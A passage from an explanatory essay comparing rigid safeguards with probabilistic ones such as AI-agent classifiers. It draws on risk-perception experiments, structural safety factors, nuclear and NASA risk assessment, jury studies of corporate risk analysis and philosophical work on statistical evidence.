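These explanations all fit the security scenarios better than the plain gambles, which involve no job and no other party, yet the plain gambles produced the stronger effect. In the gambles, people seem instead to have had a rough price in mind for making a small gamble less bad, and to have paid little attention to how much less bad it became. In the first two rows of the table, the expected loss that participants could remove ranges from $1.25 to $7.50, but all six average offers fall between $7.95 and $9.03. If people did reason this way, the result is weaker evidence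 of how they feel about certainty.

Eliminating a risk in this experiment also meant buying out of the gamble, which the researchers liken to taking out insurance. Participants weren't choosing whether to install a rigid control, and an engineer could dislike insurance but still favor firewall rules. Their answers about halving or removing a risk also didn't affect their pay, because everyone's payment depended on one choice about a different gamble, although participants didn't know which choice it would be.

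The certainty effect did appear in another part of the study. The researchers described the risks to one of three groups as chances to win $10, so removing the risk meant raising a 95% chance of winning to 100%. This group offered significantly more for certainty than the groups who saw the equivalent losses. The wording made no significant difference to what participants offered for merely improving the odds.

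Another result from the scenarios is closer to the usual argument for rigid controls. When the asset faced a 5% threat, participants offered 36% more to halve the damage than to halve its chance, though both prevent the same expected loss. At 15% they offered 19% more, and at 50% there was no significant difference. A spending cap on an AI agent limits the damage, while a classifier lowers the chance of it. Participants showed no such preference in the plain gambles, so it probably comes from something about security work.

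Security staff may discount probabilistic safeguards because they give little thought to likelihood. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2022), in *Individual Preferences in Security Risk Decision Making*, asked professionals what they consider when they assess a risk, and found that most seem to ignore probability and concentrate on impact. De Wit's 2024 dissertation, *Security risk assessment*, reports that only 34% ranked likelihood among their ten most important considerations. In a later study in the dissertation, professionals with comparable expertise gave widely differing estimates of likelihood after reading identical descriptions of a case. Someone who doesn't think in rates will give a safeguard little credit for a low miss rate. But these studies examined how people assess threats, and someone who ignores the likelihood of a burglary may still ask how often the alarm works.

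### Engineers

None of these studies sampled engineers as such, though some of the security staff no doubt had engineering training. *Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) reports the nearest thing to a figure for engineers, but its engineers were undergraduate and graduate students at Purdue University.

Each of the 91 participants, all students, had 24 units of defence to place on the links of a small network. A computer played the attacker, saw where the units were, and took the weaker of two routes to a critical machine. In three of the five networks, both routes passed through one shared link, so a unit there guarded both, while a unit anywhere else guarded only one. In the first of these networks, putting all 24 units on the shared link stopped the attack 73% of the time, compared with about 55% for spreading them evenly over all five links.

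People who overweight small probabilities will overestimate the strength of thinly spread defences. Woods and colleagues measured this tendency in a separate task and found that students who showed it more strongly put less on the shared link, but the correlation was weak (0.26 in the first network). The correlation also appeared in a network where probability weighting should have made no difference, so the measure may partly reflect skill at the task. Other habits also mattered, with some students spreading their units evenly for no good reason and others wanting to stop the attacker as early as possible. In the first network, only 26% of students put everything on the shared link.

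Engineering majors did somewhat better. With grades and other traits held constant, they put more on the shared link in the first two networks, although the difference in the second was only marginally significant. There was no clear difference in the third. This is slight evidence that engineering students handle probabilities in defence better than other students. The game can't be used to test whether they prefer rigid safeguards, because it offered no option that was guaranteed to work.

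On the evidence so far, security professionals share the certainty effect with lay people, at about the same strength or a little less, and they price risks somewhat closer to the expected loss. These experiments provide no evidence that technical training makes people unusually drawn to certainty. But the samples are small and self-selected, and most of the choices had no real consequences for participants, so a moderate difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

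No study found so far has tested engineers on a choice between a rigid safeguard and a probabilistic one of known performance. In a simple test, engineers and a comparison group would choose between, say, a rule that stops 60% of attacks and a classifier that stops 90%, with equal false alarms and some of their own pay at stake. If the engineers chose the rule more often, that would be the first direct evidence that they discount probabilistic safeguards more than other people do.

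## How did the older engineering professions come to trust margins and rules?

Experiments haven't settled how engineers choose between rigid and probabilistic safeguards, but the history of their professions shows what they have trusted at work. Structural, nuclear and space engineers argued for decades over whether to rely on fixed requirements or on estimated chances of failure. Their question differed slightly from the one about classifiers, because they were debating how to decide that a beam or a cooling pump is safe enough, and the object itself was the same either way.

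### The safety factor

A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to the load its designer expects it to carry. A beam that can hold 2 tonnes and is expected to carry 1 has a safety factor of 2. Galambos, an American civil engineer, wrote that these factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. A factor could therefore reflect long experience without anyone calculating the chance of failure.

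But strength and load both vary. Suppose many beams have an average strength of 2 and carry an average load of 1. Suppose also that strength and load vary independently, each following the bell-shaped normal curve. A beam fails when its load exceeds its strength, so the failure rate depends on strength minus load, which averages 1. The standard deviation of that difference, a measure of its spread, is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations of strength and load.

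| Spread of strength | Spread of load | Spread of the difference | Average difference ÷ its spread | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.5 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 2.0 | about 1 in 44 |

Both kinds of beam have a safety factor of 2, but the second kind fails more than 100 times as often. A builder would have to raise the second kind's average strength to about 2.8 to make it as reliable as the first without reducing the spreads. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, concludes that a single safety factor value has no engineering significance except as a kind of average, and that the probability of failure should replace it.

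Structural codes have partly adopted probabilistic methods. In reliability-based design, a code committee chooses a target probability of failure and then works out partial safety factors that will roughly achieve it across typical structures. Some of these factors increase the loads in the calculation and others reduce the strengths, and the less predictable a quantity is, the larger its factor tends to be. Because the committee has already handled the probabilities, the designer still applies a fixed rule, checking that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, calls such calculations semi-probabilistic and points out that engineers still add other safety concepts, such as robustness.

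One reason to keep the older methods is that the probabilities depend on assumptions that nobody can easily check. If strength and load in the first kind of beam follow a lopsided lognormal curve, another common choice, the chance of failure rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,400, although the averages and spreads are the same. For the second kind, the chance hardly changes. The rarer the failure, the more its estimated probability depends on the far end of a curve, where there is little data. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* warns that two roughly equally justifiable ways of writing a probabilistic code can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

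### Designing for a list of accidents

Nuclear engineers began with a rule about distance. The Reactor Safeguards Committee, which the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up in 1947, wanted every reactor surrounded by empty land. The land's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250,000-kilowatt reactor needed 5 miles. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee argued that it had to be this cautious because of its own ignorance. But the required land soon extended past the borders of Hanford, the AEC's vast plutonium site in Washington state. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

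In 1953, GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed estimating the chance of a disaster from the small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead up to it. GE realised within eight months it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and Bartel adds that its statisticians were unfamiliar with reactors and its engineers with statistics.

Reactor designers relied instead on design-basis accidents, a list of credible mishaps that a plant had to withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe or the loss of outside power. They did not have to plan for a meteor strike, because the AEC did not consider one credible. They also used cautious assumptions and defence in depth, meaning several barriers so that no single failure could cause a disaster. This approach was called deterministic, but someone still had to judge which accidents were too unlikely to put on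 the list.

The AEC's attempts to replace those judgements with numbers went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study which found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. When the AEC updated the study in 1965, it hired a contractor to estimate how likely such an accident was. One method showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

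A later dispute was about reactors failing to shut down in an emergency. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safeguards committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. GE put the odds of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in three countries put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

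Epler's estimate allowed for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same botched maintenance, both fail about once in 10,000. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of 100, however careful the rest of the calculation. So distrust of the early risk figures was often sound engineering judgement, and it doesn't show that engineers undervalue protection that usually works.

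### The study that found the wrong accidents on the list

In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team of nearly 60 experts produced the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published it that year. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It estimated how often they would fail by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to failure.

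Engineers relied heavily on fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose, for example, that a plant loses outside power once in 10 years and its backup generators fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. It will then lose all power about once in 10,000 years. Suppose a large cooling pipe also bursts once in 10,000 years, and the emergency pumps fail to respond to one burst in 100. Both will happen together only about once in a million years, so the plant's owner should worry more about the generators, even though a burst pipe is more dramatic.

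Rasmussen's team found a similar pattern in real plants. Before the study, nuclear experts commonly put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million. Wellock recounts that the study's 1974 draft put the chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that is one accident every 17 years instead of one every 1,000 years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Large pipe breaks, which had received the most attention under the deterministic rules, mattered less than people had thought. The study also found that most accidents would have smaller consequences than many people feared.

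The study's summary oversold these results. It compared the risks of reactors with those of air crashes and other hazards for which the data were far better. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methods in 1978, but criticised the summary and found that the study had understated its uncertainties. The team had examined only two reactors, had assumed that plants were running at full power, and had not treated earthquakes, fires and human error properly. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and called the study's peer review inadequate.

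Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After its ordinary pumps failed, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. The study had not predicted the exact sequence, and it had examined a reactor of a different design. It was useful because it showed engineers which kinds of accident to examine, and it could do that even though its overall risk figure was very uncertain.

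### Risk numbers in today's licensing rules

Both major investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, but the NRC adopted a general policy on it only in 1995. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the agency to using such assessment more, as far as the methods and data allowed, but as a complement to deterministic rules and defence in depth. The commissioners conceded that the deterministic approach contains "implied elements of probability", since it excludes a rupture of the reactor vessel as too improbable. They also argued that risk assessment does not create the gaps in knowledge that it often exposes.

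Not everyone at the NRC was eager to use the method. One person who commented on the draft asked for a commitment that "unfamiliar or reluctant" staff would not ignore it. Outside critics doubted the figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the industry's assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience showed.

The NRC's new licensing framework, Part 53, gave risk assessment a larger place in the rules when it took effect in April 2026. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), applicants must consider risk explicitly, but they can use probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or both. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the framework is optional and that the older, more prescriptive routes remain open.

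The NRC has also proposed changing the older rules. Power Magazine reported that the agency's July package would offer risk-informed alternatives to some long-standing prescriptive requirements. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a further proposal to apply a more risk-informed approach to earthquake design. Neither proposal was final by 22 October, when the NRC announced its first major reactor rule under the executive order behind these changes. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), that rule does no more than let applicants use test data from government reactor projects.

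Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Regulators had already seen probability used this way in the 1960s, when GE wanted the AEC to relax its requirements for containment buildings in exchange for more reliable emergency cooling. People have reason to be wary of probabilities if they mostly hear about them from companies seeking looser rules. But risk assessment can also justify stricter rules. WASH-1400 identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, and in 1988 the NRC made a rule to deal with it.

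### NASA's retreat and return

NASA also adopted fault trees in the 1960s, but Bartel recounts that it began to back away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment, first published in 2002, adds that an early Apollo calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting a crew to the Moon and back, which discouraged the agency from making such estimates until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Its engineers relied instead on listing how each part could fail and what would follow, without combining the probabilities.

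The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger and its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA staff's estimates of the risk of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

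NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, the engineers' rough figure, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure was therefore far more realistic.

Feynman also found NASA misusing the idea of a safety factor. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket by a third of its radius, and NASA officials had taken this to mean a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The designer did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the design has failed even if the bridge is still standing. A safety factor can give false confidence when people calculate it from damage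 they do not understand.

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman recalled asking three NASA engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would prevent a shuttle from completing its flight. All three engineers in this tiny sample were willing to state a chance, and their answers amounted to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that people judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement.

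After Challenger, NASA gradually returned to probabilistic methods, and its 2002 guide set out procedures for managers as well as analysts.

### What a margin covers

The best argument for margins is that they protect against dangers nobody has included in a calculation. *Principles of engineering safety*, by the philosophers Möller and Hansson (2008), collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, including safety reserves and fail-safe design. The paper argues that these principles make more sense once one distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody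 can assign a meaningful probability.

Suppose 1 in 100 designs for the first kind of beam contains an unnoticed mistake that makes the beam 25% weaker, lowering its average strength from 2 to 1.5. About 1 in 26 of these weak beams fails, which raises the overall failure rate from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,700. If the designer had aimed for an average strength of 2.5, the same mistake would have lowered it to 1.875, and the overall failure rate would have been about 1 in 100,000. The extra strength helps whether the cause is bad steel or an arithmetic mistake, and the designer doesn't have to foresee which.

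Margins help much less against gross errors. If an error halves the beam's strength, the faulty beams fail half the time with the original design and still about a fifth of the time with the stronger one. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur made a similar point about Europe's structural codes, arguing that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public and that too much emphasis on partial safety factors "disguises the real risk of failure".

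Doorn and Hansson's argument also applies more to margins than to other rigid rules. Extra steel resists a load from any source, but a list of forbidden commands doesn't block a command left off it. Design-basis accidents had the same weakness, since a plant built to survive a large pipe break could still be badly prepared for a small leak. A spending cap on an AI agent is closer to a margin because it limits the loss whatever the cause. The cap alone still doesn't show how much it improves safety, which depends, as with the two kinds of beam, on how often and how far things go wrong.

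### How the habit was passed on

Engineers trust margins partly because of how they learn their work. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* attributes the deterministic habit in structural design partly to detailed codes and partly to a lack of feedback. Engineers rarely learn the actual stresses in a finished building, and because most structures don't collapse, they seldom discover how much reserve strength those structures had. According to the chapter, this can lead some engineers to believe that absolute safety is possible. In hydraulics, by contrast, engineers can easily observe how pipes and spillways perform. A security classifier is closer to the hydraulic case because its users see at least its false alarms. It may therefore look less reliable than a control whose failures nobody counts.

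The nuclear engineers and officials who left a record had different attitudes. Some of the experts the AEC consulted for the 1957 study refused to give any probability, because a number would encourage the belief that one could be found. GE's Robert Richards, by contrast, mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment buildings. The AEC's Clifford Beck replied that GE did not see the value of independent lines of defence that differ in nature and purpose. His point is compatible with probabilistic reasoning, since barriers of different kinds are less likely to fail from a common cause.

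Hanauer, who had dismissed GE's figures as fake, said the techniques did not yet assure him that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail, that their models matched real accidents, or that there was enough data on failure rates. Better methods and longer experience could at least partly answer all three objections. When he met Rasmussen in 1972, he wondered whether the AEC dared begin such a study before it really knew how. He recruited Rasmussen anyway, and wrote that the AEC might have to settle for a study of consequences alone but wanted "to try to do probabilities".

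## Why is a failure by chance harder to defend than a failure with a cause?

The nuclear engineers who distrusted early risk figures mostly feared that the figures were wrong, but even an accurate figure can give an engineer reason to worry. Suppose an engineer approves a safeguard after tests show that it misses 1% of attacks. If a missed attack hurts somebody, the engineer will have to defend approving the safeguard while knowing this could happen.

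### Punishment for doing the sums

The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), tested whether jurors hold such knowledge against a company. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a carmaker that had kept a dangerous electrical design. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented an expected ten deaths. The courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

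Each participant read one version of the case, and the versions differed in whether and how the company had weighed the risk against the cost. Viscusi later ran a follow-up study with 206 people, and its results are in the last two rows of the table.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
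| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the compensation paid | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third company had the best argument under the usual economic test of negligence, which doesn't require a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. At $3 million per life, the safer design would have prevented $30 million of harm for $40 million. Yet the median award against it was ten times the median award against the company that had done no analysis. The analysis made the punishment larger but no more likely, since 85% of respondents wanted to punish the company that hadn't done one.

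Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, suggests that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure their award had to exceed. He also blames hindsight. After an accident, jurors see one dead person and a $400 part, and the broader calculations of costs and expected deaths no longer seem relevant. In an escalator case, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that an injured passenger comes to court as "a person, not a probability".

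The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, doubts that hindsight bias explains Viscusi's result. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable an outcome was, but all of Viscusi's participants knew the outcome, and only the company's reasoning varied. MacCoun suggests that risk analysis may clash with ordinary ideas of justice and blame. If so, the participants were objecting to a company that put a price on people's deaths and then went ahead, rather than misjudging probability.

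Real juries have reacted similarly. After a trial over a fatal fire in a General Motors pickup truck, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages on the company over burns to six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers used a 1973 memo that valued a life at $200,000 and the prevention of fuel fires at about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

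That case is poor evidence that juries punish good analysis, because the analysis was bad. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per life, a typical estimate at the time of the trial, moving the tank was worth $77 per car, about nine times its cost. His experiment is better evidence, though its participants read only a short summary and did not deliberate with other jurors. He warns that companies may respond by not analysing risks at all. When he looked into GM's later ignition-switch defect, he found no recent analyses of this kind.

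### Who accepted the risk

Following an official standard can offer some legal protection. In *Ford v. Miles*, a Texas case about a seatbelt part, the plaintiffs' expert described how Ford weighed the cost of repairs against the cost of deaths and injuries. Viscusi reports that an appeal court overturned the punitive damages because the part was consistent with parts the road safety regulator had found acceptable. But in his experiment, using the regulator's value of a life increased the award. We can't conclude from one case that courts generally forgive an approved design more readily than an approved calculation. Also, judges decided the appeal, and *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi's study, found them less inclined than jurors to demand zero risk.

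Suppose two engineers each protect a system that faces 1,000 attacks. The first installs a list of forbidden commands because an industry standard requires one, and it stops 600 attacks. The second approves a classifier with a tested miss rate of 1%, and it stops 990. After a breach, the first engineer can show that the system met the standard, and may have no record of the list's 40% miss rate because nobody measured it. The second engineer's test report shows that about ten misses were expected, which makes this engineer resemble the carmaker that did an analysis.

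The first engineer also faces some chance of failure, but a committee may already have accepted it on the engineer's behalf, as with modern structural codes. The second engineer has no such committee. If a standard specified a tolerable miss rate and a way to test for it, approving the classifier would also count as following the code.

Viscusi proposes something similar for carmakers. A company whose analysis followed federal procedures and used the government's value of life could present that analysis in its own defence. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the plaintiff could not use the analysis as evidence against the company.

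Audits and certification add to the first engineer's advantage, because an auditor can often confirm that a rule is switched on by looking at the system's settings. Checking a miss rate takes far more work. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses no more than 1% of attacks, an auditor would need to run about 300 independent test attacks with no misses. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would still fail that test more than three-quarters of the time, so a test that it would usually pass would have to be much larger.

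An auditor could check only that the company has a classifier. Certification would then be as easy as it is for the rule, but the auditor would not learn how many attacks either control stops. Audits of this kind therefore favour controls that are easy to confirm, which are often rigid.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People make a defensive decision when they knowingly pass over the option they think best for their organisation in favour of one that protects them. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, with 80% of managers admitting to at least one and 17% saying at least half were defensive. The true figures may be higher, because people tend to underreport such behaviour and managers who feared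 embarrassing answers may not have passed the survey on to their staff.

Of the examples managers gave, 35% concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. Fear of lawsuits was not the main reason. One manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, despite being fairly confident that an external one would do the job better. If engineers are like these managers, a sceptical boss may influence their choice of safeguard more than the prospect of a lawsuit does. But the survey did not ask about safeguards, and the published examples concern matters such as staffing and IT support.

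Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from rather than looking first for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and a survey can't show which caused which. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, then ran an experiment in which 315 managers responded to imagined situations at work. The managers made more defensive decisions when it felt unsafe to admit mistakes in the team and its leader also seemed inauthentic. By a first estimate, defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

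Having to answer for a decision can also improve it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically when they learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know their audience's views, and expect to be judged on how they reached the decision rather than on its outcome. People who already know their audience's views tend to move towards them. An engineer whose auditor is known to like guarantees can therefore please the auditor by choosing the rigid safeguard. If the auditor asked how the engineer had compared the two safeguards, the engineer would have more reason to work out the expected harm under each.

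### An 80% chance and an 80% reliable witness

Blame may not fully explain why chance failures are hard to defend, because people resist acting on a bare probability even when their own reputation isn't at risk. The psychologist Gary Wells demonstrated this in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). Naked statistical evidence is a statistic about a whole group, such as a company's share of the buses on a road, with nothing to connect it to the particular event.

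*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the case that Wells used. A bus runs over Mrs Prob's dog. She is colour-blind, so she can't tell whether the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company or the Grey Bus Company, the only two that use the road. In one version, the blue company accounts for 80% of the traffic there. In another, an attendant at a nearby weighing station logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and his records have been right 80% of the time.

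Both groups of mock jurors put the chance that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. A civil case requires only that a claim be more likely true than false, so both groups should have found the company liable. But only 8.2% of those who heard the traffic figure did, compared with 67.1% of those who heard about the attendant.

Wells found the same pattern with evidence from tyre tracks. Few jurors found the blue bus company liable for hitting a dog when an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of its buses and 20% of the grey company's. Many more found it liable when the official used a method that was right 80% of the time and said he believed a blue bus had hit the dog.

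*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested several explanations. Tripp reports that participants accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so they weren't simply looking for a human opinion. The best-supported explanation was that people find against the company less often when they can easily imagine that a grey bus was responsible, but this accounted for only part of the effect. In later experiments by Hal Arkes and colleagues, jurors who cleared the company also tended to agree that it would be unfair to blame it for something it had only probably done.

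The result with the computer program limits how far this research applies to classifiers. A flag on a dangerous command is a claim about that particular command, just as the attendant's claim was about a particular bus. People who reject naked statistics may therefore accept the classifier's individual verdicts. A miss rate is more like the traffic figure because it describes a whole set of attacks. So when an engineer defends a missed attack by citing the 99% that the classifier stops, listeners may believe the figure but still not accept it as a justification.

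Legal scholars disagree about whether it is reasonable to reject naked statistics. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that such evidence alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, discusses Charles Nesson's hypothetical case in which 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. If a court convicts any one of them on that evidence alone, the risk of error is a known 4%. Eyewitnesses make mistakes too, but nobody can calculate their risk of error so precisely. Shaviro doubts that the visibility of the risk justifies a strong moral distinction, but finds that the intuition that the cases differ persists. The same doubt applies to preferring a rule over a classifier merely because nobody has published the rule's miss rate.

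### Errors that need an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), gives a reason for the distinction that doesn't depend on openness. He imagines setting up his computer to choose its background colour at random, with 999,999 chances in a million of blue and one of red. He turns it on and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who knows nothing about the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen.

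Bruce is more likely to be wrong than Smith, because lighting and eyesight mislead people more often than one time in a million. Yet Smith argues that Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue, while Smith is justified only in believing that it very probably is. If Bruce is wrong, something must explain the mistake, such as a coloured lamp or sudden colour-blindness. If the screen turns out to be red, Smith's mistake needs no such explanation, because red was always a possible result.

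In Smith's terms, Bruce's belief has normic support. Evidence gives a belief normic support if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the belief to be false than true. "Normal" here means how little explanation something needs, not how often it happens. In the bus case, a wrong entry in the attendant's log would need an explanation, but a grey bus on a road with mostly blue ones would not. This fits the verdicts of Wells's jurors. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that a different theory based on explanation handles such cases better.

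Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, extend the idea from belief to risk. On the probabilistic account, an outcome is riskier the more probable it is, while on their normic account it is riskier the less explanation it would need. They compare the accounts using two imaginary bombs from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other explodes if the weakest horse in a famous race wins by a huge distance, a very weak football team beats a very strong one by at least ten goals, and the Queen unexpectedly says a sentence in Polish during a speech. Pritchard sets the odds at 1 in 14 million for both. The normic account implies that the lottery bomb is riskier, since no set of lottery numbers needs a special explanation.

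Ebert and colleagues presented the two cases to 105 people in Britain. Most judged the risks equal, as the probabilistic account implies, but roughly one in three judged the lottery bomb riskier. Participants also tended to prefer facing the bomb that depended on the strange events. These results support the normic account only modestly, because they have other possible explanations. For instance, lottery numbers are easier to imagine, and participants may not have believed the stated odds of the strange events. Using a bookmaker's quote as a guide, Ebert and colleagues estimated that those odds were closer to 1 in 125 billion.

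They also give an example that counts against their own account. A third bomb depends on a lottery with odds of about 1 in a billion. No result of that lottery would need explaining either, so on the normic account this bomb is just as risky as the first, although it is about 80 times less likely to explode. They conclude that neither account covers everything people mean by risk, and that both may be useful.

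Their normic account also fits the way people reason with checklists. It holds that the risk of at least one of several things happening is no greater than the largest of the separate risks, so if every item on a list is low-risk, the whole list is too. Probabilities, however, accumulate. Ten independent routes into a system, each with a 1% chance of a breach, together give about a 9.6% chance of at least one breach. An auditor who passes ten controls one by one and then declares the system safe may be overlooking this accumulation.

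### Applying the idea to safeguards

None of these philosophers discusses safeguards, so applying normic risk to them is an inference. If a command runs that is not on the list of permitted commands, something must have gone wrong, such as a programming error or a wrong setting. The engineer can investigate the failure and name its cause. If a classifier with a 1% miss rate misses one attack in 100, it has performed as specified, and the engineer may have no further explanation to give. People who judge risk partly by whether a failure would need explaining may therefore see the classifier as riskier, even if it lets through fewer attacks. This differs from the certainty effect, which depends on whether any chance of failure remains rather than on the kind of failure.

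The distinction between chance and cause doesn't exactly match the one between probabilistic and rigid safeguards. A list of forbidden commands also performs as specified when it lets through a dangerous command that nobody listed, though its designer can explain the failure by pointing to the gap. A classifier's miss can have a cause too, such as an attack written in a language that was rare in its training data. And a pattern of misses may need explaining even when a single miss does not. A classifier that misses 1% of attacks should miss about ten in 1,000. If its misses are independent, it has about a 0.3% chance of missing 20 or more, so an engineer who counts 20 should look for a cause.

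Victims have little reason to care whether a failure had a cause or happened by chance. Someone who loses money in a breach is no better off because an engineer can explain it. Failures with explanations can also be very common. In Smith's own example, a man would normally be home by six, but roadworks delay him day after day. Each late arrival has an explanation, yet he may be late more often than not. A rule that fails for a good reason 400 times in 1,000 does more harm than a classifier that fails by chance ten times in 1,000, if the failures are equally harmful and the harm from false alarms doesn't make up the difference.

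A defender of rules can reply that engineers can repair a failure once they understand its cause. How much this helps depends heavily on how bad the rule is at the start and how quickly engineers improve it. Suppose the list of forbidden commands misses 400 attacks in its first year, and engineers halve that number each year by closing gaps. In the seventh year, the list misses about six attacks, fewer than the ten that the classifier misses every year. But by then the list has let through nearly 800 attacks in total, and the classifier would take about 80 years to miss that many. If the list had missed only 40 in the first year, its total would approach 80, which the classifier would reach in eight years.

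The calculation also assumes that nobody improves the classifier. Engineers can retrain it on the attacks it missed, although they may have to study many misses together to find what they have in common. To do that, they need to record the misses and estimate how many more to expect. Those records would show that the company knew its safeguard would sometimes fail, and Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for that kind of knowledge.

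## When can a small failure rate be relied on?

Records of past misses help an engineer only if the failure rate behind them is believable, and the size of the rate is a poor guide to whether it is. Engineers can sometimes derive a failure rate mathematically, usually because the only uncertainty comes from random numbers that the system itself draws. More often they have to measure it by running the system many times and counting the failures. They can sometimes trust a derived rate of one in a trillion trillion, but almost never a measured rate of one in a billion hours.

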